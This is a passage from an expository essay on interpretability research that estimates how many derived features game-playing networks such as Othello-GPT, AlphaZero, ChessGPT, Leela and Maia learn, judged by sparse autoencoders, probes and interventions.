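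Sparsity alone would favour the last method, which has only one active latent, but description length favours a size in between. Doubling the SAE's dictionary to 50,000 adds one bit for each active latent, so the message gets shorter only if the number of active latents falls from 65 to 62 or fewer. Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar balance in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, those with few active latents had learned whole digits, and those with many had learned small fragments. The shortest description used pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

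The same reasoning gives a rule for splitting. Suppose a chess network has one feature for "a knight can give check" and another for "a knight can attack the queen", each present in 10% of positions. An SAE can learn these two latents, or it can learn three: check only, queen attack only, and both. The three-latent version always has fewer active latents, so it always scores better on sparsity. The table gives the bits per position needed to record which latents are active, if we encode each latent separately.

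| Positions with both features | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as often as chance predicts | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.938 | 0.859 |

When the two features occur together only by chance, the extra latent makes the message longer. It starts to shorten the message when they occur together in about 2.5% of positions. By this standard, a combination should have its own latent if it is common enough compared with its parts, which is a sensible way to decide whether a fork is a separate feature.

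The researcher still has to choose the permitted error, the precision of the strengths and the code. With a code that accounts for which latents occur together, the 5% case needs 0.848 bits with either dictionary, because the list of active latents in one determines the list in the other. The dictionaries would then differ only in how many bits it takes to describe them, and the one with two latents takes fewer. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode latents separately so that a person can understand each one on its own. That is a reasonable aim, but it concerns the reader's convenience more than the network.

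A code can also treat one feature as a special case of another. It might first record whether a position contains a check and, only if it does, whether the check is also a fork. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this always takes fewer bits than separate latents for "fork" and "check without a fork". Choosing the code with the fewest bits therefore keeps the general feature for checks, which the usual sparsity penalty would remove.

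The best dictionary also depends on how much data we describe. In a layer of width 512, each new latent adds 512 numbers to the dictionary, or 3,584 bits at 7 bits per number. If we describe a million positions, a latent that saves one bit whenever it fires has to fire in 0.36% of them to save as many bits as it adds. If we describe a billion, it has to fire in only 0.00036%. The ideal dictionary therefore grows as we describe more positions, and chess has far more positions than anyone could describe.

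*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each latent equal to its largest coefficient anywhere in the data, which discourages latents that contribute little overall. But the penalty applies only once per latent, while the latent's benefit adds up over all the inputs, so the number of latents worth having can still grow with the data.

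### Why the three counts disagree

The lone-bishop network is small enough to apply all three standards. For description length, suppose the features are either on or off, so there are no strengths to send. With 16 latents, identifying each of the two active ones takes 4 bits, or 8 bits per position. With one latent per square, identifying the active one takes 6 bits, but the dictionary has 48 more directions. At 16 numbers per direction and 7 bits per number, these take 5,376 bits, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter total description only after 2,688 positions. If the code uses the fact that one active latent is always a file and the other a rank, it needs only 3 bits for each, and the smaller dictionary gives the shorter description for any number of positions.

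| Standard | What it counts | Result for the bishop network |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic features | Directions in the exact dictionary with the fewest active per input | 64 |
| Effective features | An SAE's latents, weighted by their share of the activity | 16 or 64, depending on the SAE |
| Description length | Latents in the dictionary that gives the shortest message | 16 or 64, depending on the code and the amount of data |

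All these results follow from their definitions. They differ because having few active latents, dividing activity evenly and sending a short message are different goals. A principle can therefore fix a count, but someone still has to justify the choice of principle. The best justification would be that the resulting count helps predict what the network does.

None of the three standards accounts for how later layers use the activations. The bishop network's task, telling light squares from dark ones, requires only one derived feature, but we can't learn this from the layer that stores the files and ranks.

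One way to include use in the count is to divide up the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits each weight matrix into small pieces and then groups pieces from different matrices into components. It chooses the groups by description length, which combines the length needed to describe the components that affect the output with the length needed to record which of them each input involves. This counts mechanisms instead of properties of the input. In a chess network that applies the same weights to all 64 squares, a single component could in principle handle knight moves across the whole board. This would come closer to counting a rule once instead of once per instance, though the number of components would still depend on how the researcher weighs the two lengths.

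## Once the board is known, how much is left to learn? Evidence from Othello-GPT

The rule for a legal move in Othello fits in one sentence, but it covers about a thousand different lines of discs on an 8 × 8 board. Researchers can study Othello-GPT, a network that learned the game from lists of moves, to see whether training produces one general rule or many separate instances of it. Because the rules determine the facts about any position, researchers can check any feature they think they have found against the correct answer.

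### The game and the network

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

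Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has eight layers, a width of 512 and about 25 million parameters. Its input is the list of squares played so far, and it assigns a probability to each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc during a game. The input includes neither the rules nor any sign that there is a board. After training, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

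The network could have memorised its games. To check, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, including on openings it had never seen.

To find the legal moves, the network has to compute the colour of each disc, which the list of moves doesn't directly show because discs change colour during play. Li and colleagues first used linear probes to classify each square as "black", "white" or "empty", but the probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the problem was the labels, because the network represents each square as empty, "mine" (held by the player about to move) or "yours" (held by the opponent). With those labels, linear probes were right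 for up to 99.6% of squares.

The network also uses this information. Nanda and colleagues edited the activations so that one disc appeared to have changed sides, then compared the network's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They also found a feature for the discs that the latest move had flipped, and editing it changed the network's moves too.

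Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which makes 192 board-state features. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are separate concepts. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used a probe of the kind introduced there, which builds all 192 readings from 64 lists of numbers for the squares and three for their contents. It was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.4% for a probe that treats all 192 separately. The board alone could therefore count as 192 features or as 67.

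### A thousand lines of discs

A move is legal if the square is empty and, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of the player's own discs. In 2024, researchers trying to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT counted 1,036 such patterns: 15 to 18 for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and 19 for each of the four central squares. The central squares are never empty, so at most 960 of the patterns can make a move legal.

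*othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a neuron that detects one of the patterns that make F2 a legal move. It fires when F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine", which means a disc on F2 would trap the one on F3. The neuron then raises the score for F2. It reads the three conditions from the same directions that the board probes use. F2 has 14 other such patterns, four of which run the same way but trap a longer line.

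How many features this takes depends on how much work they share, as it did for knight forks.

| What each feature detects | Features |
|---|---|
| One complete line of discs at one place on the board | 960 |
| An opposing disc on a given square, with a line behind it that ends in "mine" | 336 |
| A line of a given length and direction, anywhere on the board | 48 |

The second option has one feature for each useful combination of square and direction. Each feature needs to check only its own square, the next square in that direction, and the next square's feature for the same direction. But the longest lines would take six sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only about three of its eight layers left after working out the board. The third option needs a network that applies the same weights to every square, as Leela's does. Othello-GPT instead applies the same weights to every move in the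 list, which doesn't help it reuse a pattern across the board.

The network's neurons mostly resemble the first option. The 2024 group treated each neuron as a detector and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is 1 for a perfect detector. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons had an F1 above 0.99 for some group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Those in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0) covered 75.2% of the patterns. With a threshold of 0.9, coverage was 90.6%. If these are shares of all 1,036 patterns, the highest possible figure is 92.7%, so the network has a good detector for nearly every pattern that can occur.

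The group then switched these neurons off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the move a neuron supports by an average of 1.5 percentage points and changed the other squares by only 0.03 points. The effect is specific but modest, since each legal move should have a probability of 10% when there are ten. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 points. The group suspects that this layer evens out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in random games.

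Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activity from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

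In a stricter test, they chose two different patterns for each playable square that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons for the first. The move lost at least 90% of its probability in 28.7% of cases when only the first pattern was on the board, compared with 9.4% when only the second was. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most cases the network could still predict the move without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting legal moves that they haven't found.

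### A rule that is sometimes wrong

The network needs features of another kind to work out the board in the first place. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows one of these through the first two layers. Letters stand for rows here and numbers for columns, so B4, C4 and D4 lie in a line below A4. The rule is that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 all belong to that player. The network applies it in three steps:

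1. A neuron in layer 0 detects that A4 is the latest move and pushes a neuron in layer 1, called L1N421, to fire.
2. Three attention heads look for B4 among the earlier moves. If it isn't there, another neuron in layer 0 fires and blocks L1N421. (There is presumably a similar check for C4.)
3. If nothing blocks L1N421, it fires and shifts the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the player who has just moved is now the opponent.

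The rule gives the right answer when the disc on A4 traps discs on B4 and C4. But A4 may be legal because it traps discs along the row or a diagonal instead, and then B4 or C4 can still belong to the other player. In a sample of 50 games, the rule gave the wrong answer for this reason seven times, and later layers corrected the mistake each time by layer 4. In six other games, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron correctly did not activate.

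This rule is a small part of the whole computation. In the one case the note measures, it accounted for 20–25% of the change in the network's representation of C4 between two layers. The 2024 group found that the rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, as a general rule for turning discs over would. Their best guess was that the network computes the board with a "bag of independent heuristics", meaning many local rules of thumb that are often right and correct one another's errors. They couldn't rule out that the network also has a single compact method.

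Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The group called these clock neurons and suggested they help because some moves become more likely as the game goes on. A corner move, for example, can't be legal in the first few moves but often is near the end. Nanda and colleagues found another sign of shortcuts from about move 30 onwards, when the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board became fully correct. When most squares are full, information about which are empty and roughly what surrounds them may be enough to predict the legal moves.

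Rules of thumb could also explain why the network still makes mistakes that a simple program never would. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by drawing each move at random from its probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout. About 0.2% of moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% of its top choices, because a random draw sometimes picks an unlikely move.

Cao and colleagues also replaced single moves in real games with illegal ones, and a linear probe on the network's activations told legal moves from illegal ones 89% of the time. A second probe, with 78% accuracy, distinguished legal moves from three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing, and making a move only the opponent could make. The training games contained no illegal moves, so training didn't require the network to learn these distinctions. The researchers didn't test whether the network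 uses them, so the distinctions may be by-products of how it tracks the board.

### Does the task require so many rules?

Othello-GPT may be larger than its task requires, as the 2024 group acknowledged. It has 16,384 neurons, about 17 for every pattern that can make a move legal, and a network of the same size can learn to play legal chess. It therefore has room to store many special cases. A smaller network might have to store features in superposition or learn a more general method.

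*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) provides a partial test. Zhang trained a network with six layers and a width of 128 on a 6 × 6 board, where only 316 patterns can make a move legal. The network ranked legal moves above illegal ones with 99.6% accuracy. Zhang then trained one transcoder per layer, each with 8,192 latents, and removed the least active latents while accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. The table also gives the share of each layer's latents that a decision tree could describe with an F1 above 0.99.

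| Layer | Latents needed | Latents with a near-perfect description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 58.1% |
| 1 | 205 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 743 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 301 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 265 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 800 | 1.8% |

So a much smaller network on a much smaller board still seems to use hundreds of features in every layer. But these are counts of latents, and there may be fewer distinct features because the transcoders contained duplicates. One latent in layer 2, which fires when the board is almost full, had 29 copies. A better way of choosing which latents to remove might also leave fewer.

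In layer 0, most latents have simple meanings, such as "nobody has played on this square yet". Zhang tested whether the network uses them by swapping the activity of two latents that identify the latest move. The swap raised the probability of a move that would be legal only after the other move from 0.05% to 14.1%, but all of these tests used a single game. In the later layers, simple descriptions nearly always fall short of the 0.99 mark. Zhang attributes this mainly to the list of about 700 board properties that the trees could use, since more powerful classifiers given the same list did little better. The later layers may therefore depend on derived features that nobody has named yet.

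The number of layers matters as well as the number of neurons. A person following a game updates the board after each move, which can take 60 steps in a row. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and it can't feed the finished board from one move into its first layer for the next. It has to estimate the board from the whole list of moves at once, using only partly computed earlier positions. It may contain many local checks because it has to do them in parallel, like the shallow circuit for addition. Its many rules could then be close to the best a network of this shape can do, even though a step-by-step program needs only one rule.

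*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, casts some doubt on the local rules themselves. It defines a rule for every line of discs that a move can turn over and reports neurons that seem to follow many of these rules. If those neurons are responsible for turning over the discs, a layer should still turn over the right ones when every other neuron is switched off. In the early layers, keeping only those neurons on worked no better than switching off every neuron. It worked better only in later layers, where many neurons matched the rules and so stayed on.

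The author had expected the test to succeed and called the result "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. The evidence is mild because the author tested only one family of rules and says the code may contain an error. The author also found a more general mechanism. Many attention heads seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that turned the disc over. A rough model of this process predicted the colours after an attention layer with 82% accuracy. If the network has one method for remembering colours across the whole board, the long list of local rules describes only part of what it does.

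### Nine features out of 180

Another 2024 experiment tested whether an SAE would find the board-state features without labels. The researchers trained their own copy of Othello-GPT, then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on one of its later layers. Probes could read 180 of the 192 board-state features well (all but the 12 for the central squares), but the SAE had a good match for only nine. A latent counted as a match if it was more active in a position with the feature than in one without it for at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs. All nine were for empty squares, which are the easiest case because the network only has to check whether that square appears in the list of moves.

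The copy had trained on just 640,000 games and made illegal moves 5% of the time, so some readers blamed the network. But another team reported very similar results for the original Othello-GPT. Changing the SAE's design and moving to earlier layers raised the number of matches from nine to 33, still less than a fifth of the total.

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, replied that an SAE need not divide the activations the way the researchers expected. As in feature absorption, the sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations of properties. Othello is an extreme case, because every square is always empty, "mine" or "yours". A dictionary with one latent for each of these states would need 64 of them to fire in every position. Fewer would have to fire if latents represented whole groups of discs. Another reader who had trained similar SAEs found that the ones for later layers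 mostly learned such combinations. This makes sense if the later layers mainly represent which moves are legal rather than the states of individual squares.

Newer SAEs do much better, but not consistently. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE, each with 8,192 latents, using Karvonen and colleagues' board-game tests. One test labels each latent with the square contents it reliably indicates, then rebuilds the board from the latents that fire. The eight SAEs had similar numbers of active latents, but their F1 scores on this test ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The network was the same each time, so most of that range must come from the SAEs. Editing experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the board and that its moves depend on this representation, but researchers who had only the 2024 SAE could easily have concluded that the network barely represents the board.

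### Legal moves and good moves

Othello-GPT supports the case for many derived features, but only for the task of finding legal moves. Even once the board is known, the network uses hundreds of pattern detectors to apply a rule that can be stated in one sentence. It was not trained to win. Its training games were random, with all legal moves equally likely, so training did not reward learning that corners are worth taking because the opponent can never flip a disc there. Strong players also have to compare legal moves, and Othello-GPT doesn't show how many more features that requires.

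Some features that matter for strategy may appear anyway. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) used SAEs to study Othello-GPT and found features for board edges in early layers and for changing discs in deeper ones. According to Zhang, it also found features for stable discs, which the opponent can no longer turn over. Stable discs help a player win, but knowing which discs are stable also helps a network keep track of colours. The same feature could therefore serve both tasks, so we can't simply add the number of features for good play to the number for legal play.

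Li and colleagues trained a second version on only about 140,000 championship games, in which people were trying to win. This network's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues also cite a finding that a network trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. These networks haven't reliably learned the rules, so they are a poor guide to the features behind good moves.

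## How many derived features have been found in chess networks?

Othello-GPT only had to find legal moves, but a network that plays chess well also has to judge which legal moves are good. Researchers have looked for the features behind those judgments in several such networks. For Leela alone, their work gives totals from two to about half a million, depending on how much checking we require before counting something as a feature.

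### Concepts from AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether AlphaZero's network had developed human chess ideas despite training without human games. They treated a concept as any function that a program can compute from a position, such as whether the side to move still has both bishops. Their list consisted of the terms that an older version of Stockfish used to score positions and 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

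Researchers used positions from 100,000 human games to train a linear probe for each concept at each of the 20 main layers of AlphaZero's network, and repeated this for many stages of its training. As a control, they trained the same probes on the network's input. Many concepts were easier to read from the inner layers than from the input, as we would expect of derived features. The input already contains all the information, but the network puts it into a form that a weighted sum can read. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluations depended mainly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later.

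McGrath and colleagues found many derived features, but they tested for a list of named concepts, so their count can't exceed the number of concepts on that list. They also point out that their probes show only correlation.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that have no names. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the activations that separates them:

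minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ denotes the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, the inequality reverses. Keeping the sum small forces most entries of v to zero.

Each such calculation produces one candidate, so the researchers could have as many candidates as they had positions to process, and the filters matter more than the number of candidates. The teachability filter kept a concept only if it helped a student, an earlier version of the network that seldom chose AlphaZero's move in positions typical of the concept. The student trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty filter then kept only directions that were easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than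 from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

The surviving concepts seem to be more than statistical accidents. Students improved more on a concept's test positions after training on examples of it than after training on other positions from AlphaZero's games. Four leading grandmasters also found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. In one example, AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, whereas most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue their kingside attack. No list of textbook concepts would have included that plan, so such lists probably miss some of what strong networks have learned.

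Schut and colleagues also roughly compared how much the network represents in human games and in AlphaZero's games. They collected activations from 17,184 positions of each kind and counted the dimensions that these spanned. In a layer near the end of the network, the human positions spanned 7,857 of a possible 16,384 dimensions, and AlphaZero's spanned 8,269. The researchers call this an informal proxy for the number of concepts, but the number of features could be lower or higher. The layer stores 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so a single feature that can occur on any square may take up 64 dimensions, which would make the count too high. Superposition has the opposite effect, because it lets features outnumber dimensions.

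### Checking latents against the board

SAEs don't need a list of concepts, but somebody still has to find out what their latents mean. Karvonen and colleagues used board games for this because a program can check the answers. Their chess network, ChessGPT, learned from the text of 16 million human games, read one character at a time. It has the same design as Othello-GPT, the benchmark's other network, and 99.8% of its moves are legal. Both networks have to work out where the pieces are, so even "there is a knight on f3" is a derived feature for ChessGPT.

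The benchmark has two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, the researchers find the latent that best detects each known property, then average the F1 scores of these latents. For board reconstruction, they rebuild the boards of 1,000 games from latents whose labels had at least 95% precision in 1,000 other games. Cao and colleagues also used board reconstruction on Othello-GPT. The table gives the best results for the contents of squares.

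| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The latents rebuild the chess board fairly well, although few match a single piece on a single square. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many latents detect an arrangement, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. The same knowledge of the board could therefore appear as 768 piece-on-square features or as common arrangements, whose number depends on the dictionary.

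They also tested properties that matter for tactics and strategy. For some of these, the next table compares the probes, the best single latent, and the best latent from an SAE trained on a network with random weights.

| Property | Linear probe | Best latent, trained network | Best latent, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
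| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| One of the player's pieces is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. One latent detects the player's queen with an F1 of 0.96, but an untrained network yields one with an F1 of 0.93, so the high score is weak evidence of a learned feature. Queens tend to leave the board as a game goes on, so a latent that responds to the length of the text can score well. Even the probes do poorly on forks and pins. ChessGPT may represent them in a way that a linear probe can't detect, or it may not represent them at all.

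Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents. The two sizes did equally well on the usual measures, which are the number of active latents and how well the network still predicts the game when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. The larger SAEs did better on coverage and board reconstruction, so researchers who relied on the usual measures could have settled for 4,096 latents and missed properties that the network represents. Part of the gain in coverage may be luck, since a larger dictionary offers more latents to pick the best from. Karvonen and colleagues tested only two sizes, so their results don't show where the improvement would stop.

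### Thirty latents for one check

One of ChessGPT's SAEs has 4,096 latents, of which about 3,900 ever fire. Thirty of them detect whether the player is in check, all perfectly by the benchmark's standards. Kutasov and Steinberg examined these 30 in a five-day project, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*. One latent responds to checks by a knight and another to checks by a rook or queen from the side. Two more seem to detect a rook or queen attacking from above, and they tend to fire together. The SAE has therefore split one property by attacking piece and direction, and duplicated some of the parts.

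When Kutasov and Steinberg raised the activity of all 30 latents, the network gave a much higher score to "K", the letter that begins a king move. The latents therefore affect its play, at least as a group. But chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so the network can detect a check from that sign. When they deleted the sign and left the moves unchanged, the 30 latents almost never fired.

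Without the plus sign, the network still made a legal move about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% with it. Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected a larger drop if the network had not detected the check. It could also predict the plus sign about 97% of the time, so it can evidently compute whether a move gives check. The 30 latents seem mostly to track a character in the input, which makes them closer to raw features than derived ones. The network's own calculation of check must be stored elsewhere. Counting these latents as features would overstate the total by 29 and still miss the derived feature.

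### Half a million latents in Leela

Lin and colleagues trained the largest set of dictionaries for a chess network. They studied BT4, a version of Leela with 15 layers and a width of 1,024, and trained a transcoder for each layer and a similar tool for each layer's attention. Each of these 30 dictionaries has 16,384 latents, for a total of 491,520. In each dictionary, 30 latents fire for each square of the board.

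Three chess players rated the transcoder's latents well above neurons for consistency. They gave the attention latents 3.73 out of 5, slightly less than the transcoder's. They also rated the complexity of the patterns, which averaged 2.25 for the transcoder, 2.54 for attention and 1.45 for neurons, so the typical latent represents something fairly simple.

Lin and colleagues then wrote rules for 21 latents and checked the rules with a program. The table shows about half of these, with layers numbered from 0.

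| Layer | What the rule describes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8 | Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 14 | The destination of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| 5 | A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| 8 | Squares where an enemy rook or queen may soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
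| 0 | Squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 1 | A threat of mate by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 7 | Squares of the same colour as the king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| 13 | A pawn capture that gives check or attacks the queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |

Simple facts about pieces and their moves tend to have high precision and recall, while tactical rules do worse on one or both. The latent for squares of the same colour as the king's is the clearest example of what low recall can mean. In every position, 32 squares meet the rule, so a latent that fired at random would have a precision of 50%. This latent fires only on squares that meet the rule, but on average it fires on fewer than three of the 32. Lin and colleagues show an example in which it marks all 32. If it does so whenever it fires, it fires in only about one position in 12.

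Nobody has said what those positions have in common. The latent may need some further condition, such as a bishop that moves on squares of that colour, or several latents may each cover some of the cases. If the others were equally narrow and never overlapped, about 12 latents would cover every case. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to splitting or absorption, and this latent looks like a case of splitting. To confirm that, researchers would have to find the latents that cover the remaining positions. Some of the low recall could also come from the test, which doesn't count a latent's activity on squares where it is below 10% of its maximum.

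The total of 491,520 adds up latents across layers, so it also counts a feature once for every layer in which it appears. Lin and colleagues list one latent in layer 7 and another in layer 8 that both mark the squares a bishop can reach. In a position where White can mate with the queen, they found three attention latents, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that each carried the information that a bishop controls the mating square. Blocking that information in all three lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 23.35%.

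The same position provides good evidence that Leela uses at least one derived feature. The latent for squares that an enemy rook defends was active on a knight's square but not on the neighbouring square where the queen would give mate. The researchers copied its activity to the mating square, as if the rook defended that square too. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, and latents in later layers that had marked the queen's attack became inactive.

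Lin and colleagues took Leela's two top-ranked moves in many positions and listed the 100 latents with the most influence on each. The two lists shared about 13 latents on average, but only about three when the network ranked one move well above the other. This suggests that Leela uses many features, with different ones for different moves. Some difference is expected, though, because two moves usually involve different pieces and squares.

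### A sample from Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained an 8,192-latent transcoder on two of Maia-3's middle layers and annotated the first latents in each layer. Since the order of latents is arbitrary, this amounts to a random sample. Latents that researchers pick for a table, by contrast, are likely to be the clearest ones.

Their captions cover 38 latents. They give a meaning for 31, call six uninterpretable, and find one only partly clear. Most of the meanings are derived features, and some are very specific:

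- an enemy knight or bishop on the edge of the board, pinned to a rook
- an empty square next to a rook in the corner
- an enemy king in danger of mate on its back rank
- a square to which a pawn can advance to attack a bishop

If the same share holds for the whole dictionary, a person could describe about 6,700 of the 8,192 latents. But Monroe and colleagues based the captions on the positions where each latent was most active, and didn't measure precision or recall. Two of the captions also contain alternatives, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", which suggests each of those latents mixes two features.

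The sample also contains a possible duplicate. Of the 20 latents from the earlier layer, one marks squares contested by pawns of both sides, and another marks squares controlled by pawns of both sides. A random sample of 20 out of 8,192 latents would contain one such pair on average only if each latent had about 43 near-copies. A single pair is weak evidence for that much duplication. The two latents more likely differ in some way that the short captions omit.

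### Ninety-three labels for 16,384 latents

Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3, also predicts the move that a player with a given rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) described SAEs for each of Maia-2's two transformer layers. They tried dictionaries from one to 16 times the layer's width of 1,024. To choose among them, they labelled positions for 93 concepts, of which 29 are properties such as checks and open files and 64 record where pieces stand. They scored each SAE by how well its best latent for each concept separated positions with the concept from those without it.

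The largest dictionary tested, with 16,384 latents, scored best in both layers, so an even larger one might have scored higher. The score also favours large dictionaries to some extent because, like coverage, it uses the best latent for each concept. Even if all 93 concepts matched different latents, those latents would make up less than 1% of the dictionary.

Jiao and colleagues used probes to read a separate list of 172 concepts from the network, with an average accuracy of 96%. The list is among the largest sets of derived features read from a chess network, but 128 of the concepts are one rule, that a piece has more attackers than defenders, repeated for each square and each side. If we ignore squares and sides, the list has 17 rules.

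Setting Maia-2 to a lower rating hardly affected the accuracy of the probes, although it made the network play much worse. The researchers studied positions in which it blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. At ratings below 1200, it found the best move 14.4% of the time on average. When they amplified up to 20 latents associated with a relevant concept, such as a threatened piece, that average rose to 42.7%. Amplifying random latents raised it only to 16.3%.

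These latents affect the choice of move, at least in groups. The result also weakens the link between features and playing strength, because the same network can play well or badly while representing the same measured concepts. The result doesn't show that a network trained only to play weakly would have learned all of those concepts.

### Who chose the numbers

The dictionaries in these studies have similar sizes, but that isn't because the researchers found similar numbers of features.

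| Network | Layer width | Latents per width | Dictionary size | How the researchers set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessGPT | 512 | 8 or 16 | 4,096 or 8,192 | Tried both |
| Maia-3 | 1,024 | 8 | 8,192 | Fixed in advance |
| Maia-2 | 1,024 | 16 | 16,384 | Best of a range that ended at 16 |
| Leela BT4, transcoders | 1,024 | 16 | 16,384 | Fixed in advance |
| Leela BT4, attention | 1,024 | 16 | 16,384 | Matched to the transcoders |

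Each dictionary's size is the layer's width multiplied by 8 or 16. Leela's and Maia-2's dictionaries are the same size, even though Leela plays at grandmaster level and Maia-2 imitates mostly amateur players. With the same multiplier, a version of Leela twice as wide would have had 32,768 latents per dictionary, regardless of what it had learned.

These sizes don't give an upper limit on the number of features either, because a dictionary can reproduce a layer's activations without containing all of its features. Jiao and colleagues report that Maia-2's predictions stay nearly the same when its activations pass through the SAE, so the 16,384 latents capture most of what the rest of the network uses from that layer. But the layer consists of only 1,024 numbers, so 2,048 latents would be enough to reproduce it perfectly, with one for each number's positive values and one for its negative values.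 Most of those latents would mean nothing to a person.

### How many features have passed every test

A lower limit is easier to defend. A latent should count towards it if a rule describes when it fires, it doesn't duplicate another latent on the list, and changing it changes the network's play. A latent with low recall can still count, because if the rule nearly always holds when the latent fires, the latent represents something real, even if the rule is too broad.

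Of the 21 latents in Leela that Lin and colleagues checked, 11 had a precision of at least 95%. Three of these only detect a type of piece. The other eight represent different derived features, such as the squares a knight can reach. In the position they analysed most closely, the researchers changed two of the eight one at a time, the latent for squares a rook defends and the one for coming checks by a rook or queen, and each change affected the choice of move. Counting only latents with both this precision and an observed effect on the move, the lower limit for Leela is two derived features, out of nearly half a million latents.

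The count for Leela is only two because a person has to write each rule and design each intervention, so it is not an estimate of what Leela has learned. Lin and colleagues found that language models still struggled to interpret the latents reliably, even when given the board and the squares where a latent fired. Including concepts that researchers tested through groups of latents would add at most 71 from Maia-2, the number for which Jiao and colleagues had enough positions to try amplification. They report the average effect, so amplification may have had no effect for some of the 71. Many of the 71 may also be the same rule on different squares.

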